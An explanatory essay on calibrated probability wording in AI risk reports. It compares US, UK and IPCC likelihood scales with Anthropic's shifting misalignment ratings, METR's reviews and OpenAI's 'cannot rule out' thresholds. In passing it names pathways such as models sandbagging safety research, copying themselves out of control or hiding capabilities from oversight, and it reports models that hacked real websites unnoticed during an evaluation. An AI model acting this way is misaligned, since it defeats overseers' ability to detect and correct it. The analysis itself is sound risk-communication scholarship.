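# Calibrated probability language for AI risk statements

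## What probability words are meant to convey

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers cannot tell from these two terms alone how much more probable the harm has become.

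Likelihood terms are words or phrases for how probable an event is, such as "unlikely", "almost certain" and "a remote chance". Their vagueness matters little in conversation, but it matters more when a government or a company has to act on them. Several institutions have published scales that give each term a band, which is the range of probabilities it covers. Calibrated language uses likelihood or confidence words with meanings fixed in advance by a published scale. US and UK intelligence agencies use it, as does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, traced the American effort to his discovery that writers and readers had attached very different odds to the same phrase.

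AI developers use likelihood terms mostly in two kinds of document, system cards and risk reports. A system card is released with a model and gives the results of tests on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, covers evaluations in chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. A risk report is published by a developer to assess the catastrophic risk from its models and safeguards taken together. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling such risks. It covers all the company's models, including those that only its own staff use, and its summary table gives ratings such as "very low but not negligible" without probabilities.

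Many statements in both kinds of document concern a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on what the model can do, so a model may be well past one and still be unlikely to cause harm because its safeguards work.

### What a statement of risk can specify

A complete risk statement gives an event, a period, a severity, a likelihood, a level of confidence and a baseline. This invented example includes all six: "We judge, with low confidence, that there is a 1% chance that during 2027 someone will use our model to release a pathogen that kills more than 1,000 people, on top of the chance that other developers' models already create."

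A 1% probability stated without a time period could apply to a year or a decade. If the yearly chance stays at 1% and the years are independent, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, so two assessors who agree about the risk could publish numbers nearly ten times apart. The UK government avoids this ambiguity in its National Risk Register, a public list of possible emergencies. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments assess the likelihood that a "reasonable worst-case scenario" will occur within five years, or within two years for malicious risks such as terrorist attacks.

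Without the severity, the sentence would cover every release of a pathogen, including those that kill nobody. That broader class of events must be at least as probable, so "1%" would be a more reassuring claim than the developer meant to make. Without the event, a reader who wants to prepare would not know whether to think about laboratories or power grids. Readers can also mistake which event a developer has rated. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that substantially contribute to later catastrophic outcomes". The event there is the contributing action, which could well happen without a catastrophe following.

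Readers are perhaps least likely to notice when the baseline is missing. Suppose other developers' models alone create a 3% chance of the attack. The invented sentence then implies a total of 4%, but a reader who sees it without its last clause may take the total to be 1%. Anthropic distinguishes the "marginal" risk of its systems, which is the risk they add to that from other developers' systems, from "absolute" risk. It defines absolute risk, a little unusually, as the level that would exist across the industry if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. That hypothetical total could be higher or lower than the real one.

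The sentence "someone could use our model to release a pathogen" is compatible with one chance in a million and with nine in ten, because "could" doesn't state a likelihood. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), requires US intelligence analysts to reduce ambiguity by addressing "the likelihood, timing, and nature of the outcome".

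### Likelihood and confidence

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone who has examined the coin can state that figure with high confidence. An engineer guessing whether an untested device will work on its first trial may also say 50%, but with low confidence, because the design has no track record and she has no reason to lean either way. The two likelihoods are the same, but new evidence should change her estimate more than the estimate for the coin. If she starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally credible, one successful trial raises her estimate to 67%, and five in a row raise it to 86%. Five heads in a row should leave the estimate for the coin at or very near 50%.

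Likelihood is how probable the event is, while a confidence level describes how good the evidence and understanding behind that judgement are. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) ties analytical confidence to the "soundness and stability of the foundations" of an assessment, and notes that it can also explain how susceptible a judgement is to change. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is.

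IPCC authors choose among five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". A "low" confidence level measures something different from a "low" risk rating from Anthropic. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, told IPCC authors to base the level on the evidence and the degree of agreement, and not to interpret it as a probability. They also said not to use "about as likely as not" to express lack of knowledge. Under that rule, the engineer should describe how thin her evidence is and omit the 50%.

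A statement can express both likelihood and confidence. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) quotes an IPCC judgement, made with medium confidence, that a doubling of carbon dioxide is "very unlikely" to warm the planet by more than 6°C. The IPCC put the chance at 10% or less and considered the basis for that figure middling. ODNI forbids US analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence.

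Some recent statements about AI risk are about confidence in an assessment. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in August that it was "less confident" in its assessment of an unreleased internal model because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in capability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's claim that catastrophic risk from automated research and development was very low, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. The risk could still be very low even if the published case for that claim is weak.

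The change from "very low" to "low" is harder to classify as a change in likelihood or in confidence. According to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's arguments pointed to "very low", but the company chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. When a reassuringly low probability rests on an argument that might be wrong, more doubt about the argument also raises the probability. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% if the argument is sound and 5% if it is not. An assessor who gives the argument a 1% chance of being unsound should put the overall probability at about 0.06%. If that doubt grows to 5%, the overall probability rises to about 0.26%, more than four times as high, with no new sign of danger in the model itself.

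### Probability times harm

"Risk" is ambiguous too. In everyday speech it often means the chance of something bad. In technical use it also takes in how bad the thing is: Mastrandrea and colleagues call risk a function of probability and consequence. The simplest such function is the product,

risk = probability × harm,

which gives the expected harm. A 10% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people comes to 100 expected deaths. So does a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that kills a million, although that accident is a thousand times less probable. "Low risk" may therefore describe a small chance of a vast harm, and a reader who takes the phrase as a bare probability cannot recover the size of the harm from it.

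Anthropic does reason in expected harm. In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic considers AI models that cause a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and concludes that the expected harm from this is about half that of the catastrophe risk itself. The increase in probability could be tiny in absolute terms: if the catastrophe had a 0.2% chance to begin with, the models would add 0.1 percentage points. In the August report, as Zvi relays it, the company defined misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that nothing mitigates, and split each component into three factors:

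risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm left unmitigated.

If, to use made-up values, a disaster had a 1% chance of happening and would kill 10,000 people without safeguards, and the safeguards missed a fifth of the harm, the expected toll would be 20 deaths. This is the residual risk, which is what remains after the assessor has counted the safeguards. Residual uncertainty is what the assessor still does not know about that risk. If she cannot tell whether the safeguards miss a fifth of the harm or three fifths, the residual risk could be anywhere from 20 to 60 expected deaths. An extra safeguard may reduce the residual risk without making her any more certain of its size.

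Emergency planners often keep likelihood and impact separate. The Cabinet Office's *Civil nuclear accident* entry in the National Risk Register has a separate key for each. The entry gives such an accident a very low likelihood, but British law still requires planning for scenarios well beyond the reasonable worst case.

### Three published scales

The table lists the likelihood terms of the US, UK and IPCC scales from least to most probable. Terms in the same row are not equivalent.

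| ICD 203 (United States) | Probability yardstick (United Kingdom) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
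| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

"Unlikely" means 20–45% to a US analyst and 0–33% to an IPCC author. A US analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", a UK analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", and an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". An IPCC author may call a 3% chance "unlikely", but a US analyst has to write "almost no chance" or "remote". Kent told his readers that "unlikely" meant about one chance in four, which falls within the US, UK and IPCC ranges for the word.

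The IPCC's bands overlap because most of them run all the way to 0 or 100%. An outcome with a 0.5% chance is at once unlikely, very unlikely and exceptionally unlikely, and the choice of term depends on how much the author is prepared to claim. Mastrandrea and colleagues explain the overlap by noting that if an outcome is "likely", at 66% or more, every alternative to it is automatically "unlikely". They also treat the boundaries as fuzzy. The US bands meet at their edges, so 20% belongs to two of them. The UK bands leave gaps, for example between 20 and 25% and between 35 and 40%, and on a strict reading the UK yardstick has no term for exactly 50%.

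All three scales are coarse at the bottom, where catastrophic risks may well lie. Some emergency planners use finer bands for low probabilities. The Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), a register of local emergencies in one English county, defines "very low" likelihood as under 0.2%, "low" as 0.2–1% and "very high" as anything above 25%. A 30% chance is therefore "very high" in Staffordshire but "unlikely" on every scale in the table. Nothing indicates that Anthropic's ratings use the Staffordshire values. Even if they did, a move from "very low" to "low" could mean a rise from 0.19% to 0.21% or from one in a million to 1%.

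Calibrated language is different from calibrated forecasting, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 20% to each of a hundred events is well calibrated if about twenty of them occur. An analyst could follow ICD 203 exactly, call fifty events "unlikely" and see thirty-five of them occur. Her forecasts would be badly wrong even though her language was calibrated. Readers could establish the error only because "unlikely" has a fixed probability range, and ODNI says one reason to write clearly is that it "permits assessment for accuracy". For a single rare catastrophe, this check is weak even if the forecast is a number, because a year in which nothing happens is almost as probable if the yearly chance is 10% as if it is 0.1%.

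## Developers' ratings: "very low", "low" and "unlikely"

Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models at least five times between October 2025 and August 2026. The rating changed by one word over those ten months, although Anthropic's models and the event it was rating both changed a great deal.

### Anthropic's wording, October 2025 to August 2026

The pilot report of October 2025 concerned Claude Opus 4. In the post announcing it, Bowman and colleagues called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In the report itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote "very low, but not completely negligible" in the summary and "very low but not negligible" in the introduction. Presumably all three phrases mean the same thing. The second half of each implies that the risk is above some minimum, which Anthropic did not specify. Anthropic said it gave no number because it did not think it understood the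 pathways to catastrophe well enough to reach "a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate". That is a better argument against a single figure than against a range. If half the staff had favoured 0.1% and the other half 1%, the company could have published that range without a consensus.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 again used the phrase "very low but not negligible", as did the wider Risk Report of that month. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview changed the wording to "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing this model. Because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases, it also gave less weight to one of its usual arguments, that a new model resembles earlier ones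 that showed no signs of dangerous goals.

To reach the April rating, Anthropic assessed the risk that the model would attempt a harmful action and the risk that an attempt would succeed. With numbers for both, a reader could calculate the overall risk. For example, a hypothetical 2% chance of an attempt and 5% chance of success would give a risk of 0.1%. The word "higher" could describe a fourfold increase in risk since the previous model, if both chances had doubled, or an increase of a tenth, if only one had risen by a tenth.

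By August the rating was "low", and Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

| Date | Main models | What Anthropic rated | Pathways | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Misaligned actions that contribute to later catastrophic outcomes | 9 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage that raises the risk of future catastrophic outcomes | 8 | Very low but not negligible |
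| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Actions that raise the risk of future significantly harmful outcomes | 6 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff use | Catastrophic harm expected from misalignment after safeguards | 8 | Low |

The ratings in the last column describe four different events, so they should not be read as a time series. In February the threat included "more innocent mistakes" by models in high-stakes situations. In April Anthropic excluded honest mistakes, which should lower the probability, but it also widened the outcome from "catastrophic" to "significantly harmful", which should raise it. It also left out pathways that depend on use outside the company, because only certain customers had access to Mythos Preview. Each change has a sensible reason, but nobody outside Anthropic can work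 out their net effect, and the comparison "higher than for previous models" spans all of these changes.

### The February table

Anthropic summarised its February findings in a table with one rating for each of four threats.

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-stakes sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development (R&D) | Very low |
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
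| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

Below the table, the company wrote that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models". If "very low" and "low" are separate bands, that sentence contradicts three of the four rows. The sentence and the table are consistent if "low" covers everything below some upper limit, just as the IPCC's "unlikely" includes "very unlikely". "Very low" would then be a stronger claim that implies "low".

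In the pilot report, Anthropic also appears to use "very low" and "low" for overlapping ranges of probability. It called the overall risk "very low" and wrote in the next sentence that several threat models had "similar but low levels of absolute risk". The overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from any one threat model, so the two sentences could not both be true if the ranges were separate.

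The meaning of the August change depends on which reading is correct. If the bands are separate, the developer was saying that the risk had gone up when it moved from "very low" to "low". If "low" includes "very low", the developer was only withdrawing its assurance that the risk was very low, and the risk itself may not have changed.

The table rates automated R&D "very low" without adding "but not negligible", and it isn't clear whether Anthropic considered that risk negligible or simply left the phrase out. The company commits in the body of the report to assessing both marginal and absolute risk, but the table gives a single rating for each threat and doesn't label it as marginal or absolute. Of the four entries, the one for novel weapons most clearly separates the level of risk from Anthropic's uncertainty about it, using one word for the level and a separate phrase for the uncertainty.

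### The search for a definition

Anthropic does not appear to have published definitions of "very low" or "low" as risk ratings. Zvi, who worked through the 186-page August report, wrote that he did not think there was a strict definition, and that the conclusion was therefore bound to be "kind of vibey".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, does define other vague expressions. "Competitive costs" means within a factor of five, and a "small number" of specialists means, for example, hundreds. The policy illustrates "double the rate of progress" with a ninefold effective scale-up in a year that becomes 81-fold. Its recommendations aim to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low" and to ensure that attackers do not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but neither phrase has a figure beside it.

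Anthropic described the likelihood of sabotage with examples instead of numbers. It wrote in February that it would consider the harm "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work. If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, the harm would be "highly plausible". These examples help readers interpret the terms, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell between the two. It could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not fully reliably, in settings both with and without human operators. In April Anthropic kept the second example but replaced the rough likelihood with a comparison, saying that the "impact of concern" would be "higher".

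Anthropic has quantified a vague idea before. In the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, it argued that its training tasks were too "narrow" to encourage a model to seek power, but admitted that it knew of no satisfactory definition of narrowness. So it asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score every training environment from 0 to 100 for this concern. Apart from a few environments where the scoring failed, none scored above 18. A model may not be a good judge of its successor's training, but Anthropic can repeat the scoring and compare the results.

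In August the company also put numbers on one of its threats. As Zvi relays them, a catastrophe from a novel chemical or biological weapon requires three steps. A well-resourced group must try to develop the weapon (1–10% for each threat actor), the attempt must succeed (1–10%), and someone must then use or accidentally release the weapon (5–20% per decade). Multiplying the low ends gives

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000 per actor,

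and multiplying the high ends gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500 per actor.

Anthropic's overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what about ten such actors would produce.

The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. A US analyst would call the top, 2% in a decade or roughly 0.2% a year, a "remote" chance, and an IPCC author would call it "very unlikely". The bottom is far below 1%, where the US scale begins. Even small chances matter here because the harm would be so large. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Anthropic noted that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. At 0.2% a year, the figure would still be in the tens of billions.

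Zvi thinks these estimates are too low and, because they are numerical, can dispute them individually. He calls the 5–20% for use or release "crazy low" given the history of accidents, and he expects that large states would attempt such weapons more often than 1–10% suggests if they believed they could succeed. His disagreement with Anthropic's misalignment rating is harder to pin down because he prefers a different word, and the difference between the two words can't be measured.

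### The change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic based its August rating for misalignment on a series of linked claims, with likelihoods given in words. It argued that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight without leaving evidence. It thought a model was "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment across a wide range of situations. If one did, Anthropic judged that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm.

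None of these terms has a defined numerical range, so a reader cannot multiply the probabilities. Substituting ranges from published scales shows how much the result depends on the missing numbers. To a US analyst, "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%. If "somewhat likely" meant the same as "likely", safeguards would fail 20–45% of the time, and the chance that such misalignment exists and escapes mitigation would be between 1% and 9%. The IPCC's ranges would put that chance between 0 and 3.4%. Anthropic presumably had much smaller chances in mind, since it went on to call the risk from these sources very low.

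Zvi took "somewhat likely" to mean "not that likely", and still thought the rating was too generous. He argued that if this kind of misalignment exists, everyone has missed it, and people are unlikely to have mitigated a problem they haven't noticed.

Anthropic published a rating of "low", although it said its arguments "likely still support" "very low". It chose the higher rating out of caution and because its uncertainty had increased. In February it had rated the risk "very low" and stated its uncertainty about novel weapons alongside the rating. This time it included the uncertainty in the rating itself, so a reader who saw only the word "low" could not know that the company's central argument still led to "very low".

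The August report also raised its rating for non-novel weapons from "very low" to "low". The misalignment rating had risen because Anthropic trusted an argument less, but this one rose because a safeguard had been weaker than the company believed. Anthropic had discovered that traffic from the vendors who supply it with human feedback had bypassed its biological classifiers, the filters that block help with weapons. By Zvi's account, the gap lasted almost a year and involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (2026)*, a blog commentary for cybersecurity readers, connects this gap to the rating change, which was retroactive. Anthropic now considered the February risk to have been "low", although it had called it "very low" at the time.

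Anthropic's decision to round its misalignment rating up has much to recommend it, since a company that rates the danger of its own products has an obvious incentive to round down. Anthropic also published its reasoning, so outsiders know that the rating was higher than the argument supported. Rounding up makes sense as a matter of probability too, because doubt about a reassuring argument is a reason for a higher estimate. Zvi, who generally considers Anthropic too optimistic, agreed with the decision. He would have chosen "low" even if he had accepted every claim, because the whole model of the risk might be wrong.

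Anthropic's explanation for the "low" rating can be read in two ways. If doubt about the argument raises the probability of harm, "low" is Anthropic's estimate, and the remark that "very low" probably still holds is confusing. If the company still believes that the risk is very low, "low" overstates its belief by an unknown amount. A return to "very low" in the next report could then mean that Anthropic had improved its safeguards, or only that its staff felt surer of the same ones. A regulator would want to know which, since poor safeguards call for better ones and poor evidence calls for more testing. ODNI's rule against mixing confidence and likelihood in one sentence is meant to keep readers of US intelligence from confusing the two.

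The cybersecurity incidents do not settle the matter, because they are a reason both to think harm more probable and to be less certain. Zvi points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites on three of them. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of its own records. Several of Anthropic's claims depend on its noticing when a model misbehaves, and missing an incident for months is evidence that it notices less than it thought.

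### How expert readers handled the words

METR apparently treated "low" and "very low" as interchangeable in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The risk from Claude Opus 4 is "low" in the executive summary, "very low" in the table of conclusions, and "very low" and then "low" in consecutive paragraphs after the tables. The wording varied despite METR's unusually good access to the pilot report, which included the unredacted text, written answers and interviews with staff.

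METR rated a disagreement with the report "critical" only if it was likely to affect the report's key conclusion. It found no critical issues, three significant ones and nine minor ones. The meaning of that verdict depends on whether the key conclusion is that the risk is "very low" or "low", because good evidence that the risk is low rather than very low would be critical only in the first case.

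METR expressed its confidence more carefully than it expressed likelihood. Its table has separate columns for the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and METR's agreement with the claim, so METR could agree that the risk was very low while marking the reasoning as flawed. Its main objection was that Claude Opus 4 might do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. METR thought this unlikely, but the possibility slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

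METR (2026) similarly agreed with the "very low but not negligible" rating for Claude Opus 4.6, but called several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

In May, METR reviewed the automated R&D section of the February Risk Report. It published an original review and an updated one, which anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

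Journalists and bloggers lost the difference between the ratings simply by leaving out words. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) dropped "very" from the sabotage rating and gave it as "low, but not negligible". Six months later, Axios reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate to "low". A reader who had relied on the February article would have seen no change. The February headline was also about misuse by people, whereas the rating was for actions that models take largely on their own.

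The cybersecurity commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* is similarly puzzling. It says the risk from automated R&D "stays at" low, with less conviction, but the February table rated it "very low". The blogger may have relied on the sentence beneath the table, or Anthropic may have changed the rating in the meantime, after METR's review.

Zvi disagreed about the level itself. He thought "very low" would be misleading "at best", considered "low" the minimum and leaned towards "medium". He also wrote that catastrophic harm in the near term is "clearly still unlikely". The two judgements are consistent if "medium" accounts for the severity of the harm and "unlikely" refers only to its probability. They would look odd to anyone who read both as probabilities, especially to a US analyst, for whom "unlikely" begins at 20%.

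### From nine pathways to one rating

In the pilot report Anthropic considered nine pathways to catastrophe. They include models that quietly underperform on safety research, models that copy themselves out of the company's control, and models that distort decisions within a major government. METR accepted that if each of the nine contributes little expected risk, the overall risk is low. That depends on how little each contributes. If the pathways are independent and each has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is

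1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 8.6%.

At 5% each, it is

1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%.

These numbers are illustrative and are not Anthropic's. Many people would call 5% low, and few would say the same of 37%.

The problem remains with smaller probabilities. Nine independent events at 0.15% would each be "very low" on the Staffordshire scale, but the chance of at least one happening would be about 1.3%, which is above the "low" range.

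The assumption of independence is probably false, because Anthropic's case against most of the pathways relies on the same few claims about what its models can do and hide. With nine pathways at 1% each, the total must lie between 1%, if all nine would happen together or not at all, and 9%, if no two could happen together. Dependence therefore tends to lower the total, but it also means that the estimates can all be wrong at once. In the August report, as Zvi notes, Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if its models did have strong covert capabilities. If Anthropic is wrong about those capabilities, the probability of every pathway could be 5% rather than 1%.

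Adding up the component risks also raises a problem for Anthropic's August rating. Anthropic rated the risk from engineered misalignment as "low". This is misalignment that someone causes deliberately, for example by poisoning the training data. Zvi observed that the total risk must then be at least "low", however small the other risks are. On that view, Anthropic didn't need to cite caution, because its rating of engineered misalignment already ruled out "very low". The argument fails only if Anthropic's "low" includes "very low", in which case the announced increase may not have been an increase in risk.

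### What "low" permits

Anthropic also uses "low" for the level of risk it is prepared to accept. In February it said that the risks were low for every threat and, "with this in mind", concluded that its continued development of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society. In April it wrote that it would have to make faster progress on safeguards to "keep risks low". Zvi reports that after the August increase, Anthropic again concluded that its work passed the test.

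Both conclusions may be right, since a somewhat greater risk can still be worth taking for large enough benefits. But Anthropic does not state the rating at which its answer would change. Zvi's preferred word, "medium", might or might not have been enough to fail the test. Without a number or a stated limit, a critic who persuaded Anthropic to change the word could not predict whether the company would act differently.

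Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, a model still unreleased in mid-August, because the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. Readers could not rank that statement above or below Anthropic's "low", because OpenAI was describing what its model might be able to do, while Anthropic was describing the harm it expected to remain after safeguards.

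## "Cannot rule out" and other statements about thresholds

"Cannot rule out" means that the evidence was not enough to exclude something. This can be true whether the probability is 0.1% or 90%, so the phrase is not a likelihood term. Before taking an X-ray, a doctor cannot rule out a fracture in a patient with a bruised wrist or in one with a visibly deformed wrist, although the second patient is much more likely to have one.

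The meaning of "cannot rule out" depends on how sure a developer must be before ruling something out. If the developer must be 99.9% sure that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the phrase implies only that the probability of the capability is above 0.1%. If the developer only needs to be 80% sure, it implies a probability above 20%. In both cases, the phrase sets a minimum probability but no maximum. The most useful question about each statement is what test result would have led the developer to rule the capability out.

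### Four precautionary classifications

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes, has two capability levels. "High" capabilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards against them before release. "Critical" capabilities present a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards against them during development as well.

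The wording in the table comes from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and three OpenAI documents: the system card for ChatGPT agent, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Date | Model and threshold | Wording | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 | "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" | Filters against help with biological weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model |
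| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, High in biology | "do not have definitive evidence" | The safeguards for High models, including refusals and expert review of suspicious requests |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity | "cannot rule out the possibility" | The safeguards for High models, including monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" | A pause in internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, and monitoring of all the model's work as an agent |

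For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published some of the results it would have accepted. In a trial described in the model's system card, groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic concluded that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it "sufficiently close" that the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

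That seems reasonable with groups this small. Anthropic reported plus or minus 13 points for both averages, and if the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

The results of the other tests were mixed. Claude Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have worried Anthropic and one fewer than its predecessor. But specialists from Deloitte who questioned the model for three days reported substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would be grounds for ruling the danger out and a score above 80% would be grounds for ruling it in. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model in the same system card, scored 55% and 64%, between the two limits, but Anthropic still ruled out the need for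 ASL-3 because the model's other results were lower. So a reader could not have predicted Anthropic's decision about either model from the numerical limits alone.

Anthropic has also described the decision with slightly different standards. In the report on its safeguards, it wrote that it "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3. Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the launch announcement, in which Anthropic wrote that "clearly ruling out" the risk was not possible. Looking back, Anthropic wrote that it could no longer "confidently rule out" such help. The adverbs weaken the statement, since a company may be able to rule something out, but not clearly or confidently.

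OpenAI used the opposite wording for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and carry out tasks, when it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This wording reports a failure to prove danger, while "cannot rule out" reports a failure to exclude it. Both failures usually occur together, when the evidence is inconclusive. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on a virology test, and it scored below the median expert when correcting laboratory protocols. But on ten difficult questions that required searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

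OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that several minor improvements could together move a model over the threshold. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a gradual change, but it also makes High very hard to rule out for any later model, because a model slightly better than one that may already be High may be High too. OpenAI repeated the sentence about definitive evidence almost word for word when it released GPT-5.

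### What a passed test implies

The standard was clearest for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. It chose a benchmark for each skill and set a "canary threshold" on each. OpenAI considered passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a single failure would have ruled High out, while three passes meant only that the model might be High.

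GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, solved 8. An attack counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. OpenAI had ruled the predecessor out because it was not consistent enough. On the benchmark for consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about three successes in roughly a hundred attempts. A small change in score can therefore move a developer from "does not reach" to "cannot rule out", even if the probability that the model is dangerous has hardly changed.

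The probability after a pass depends on how many harmless models would also pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a model being High is 20% before testing and that every High model passes. If 90% of the models below High would pass as well, the probability after a pass is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 22%,

so the tests have taught the developer almost nothing. If only 2% of them would pass, it is

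0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 93%.

"Cannot rule out" would truthfully describe both results. OpenAI listed several reasons a model might pass without being High. For instance, its simulated networks lacked the active defenders that a well-protected target would have. Those reasons suggest that the 2% figure would be too low, but they don't show by how much.

Other people soon made the statement more definite. The system card said that OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity because it "may be" capable enough, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that it was the first model that "hits 'high'" in that category. Fortune (2026) reported his post alongside the company's more guarded wording.

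### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

OpenAI based its August 7, 2026 statement about Astra on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments from the preceding days. It gave the definition of Critical but no scores. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

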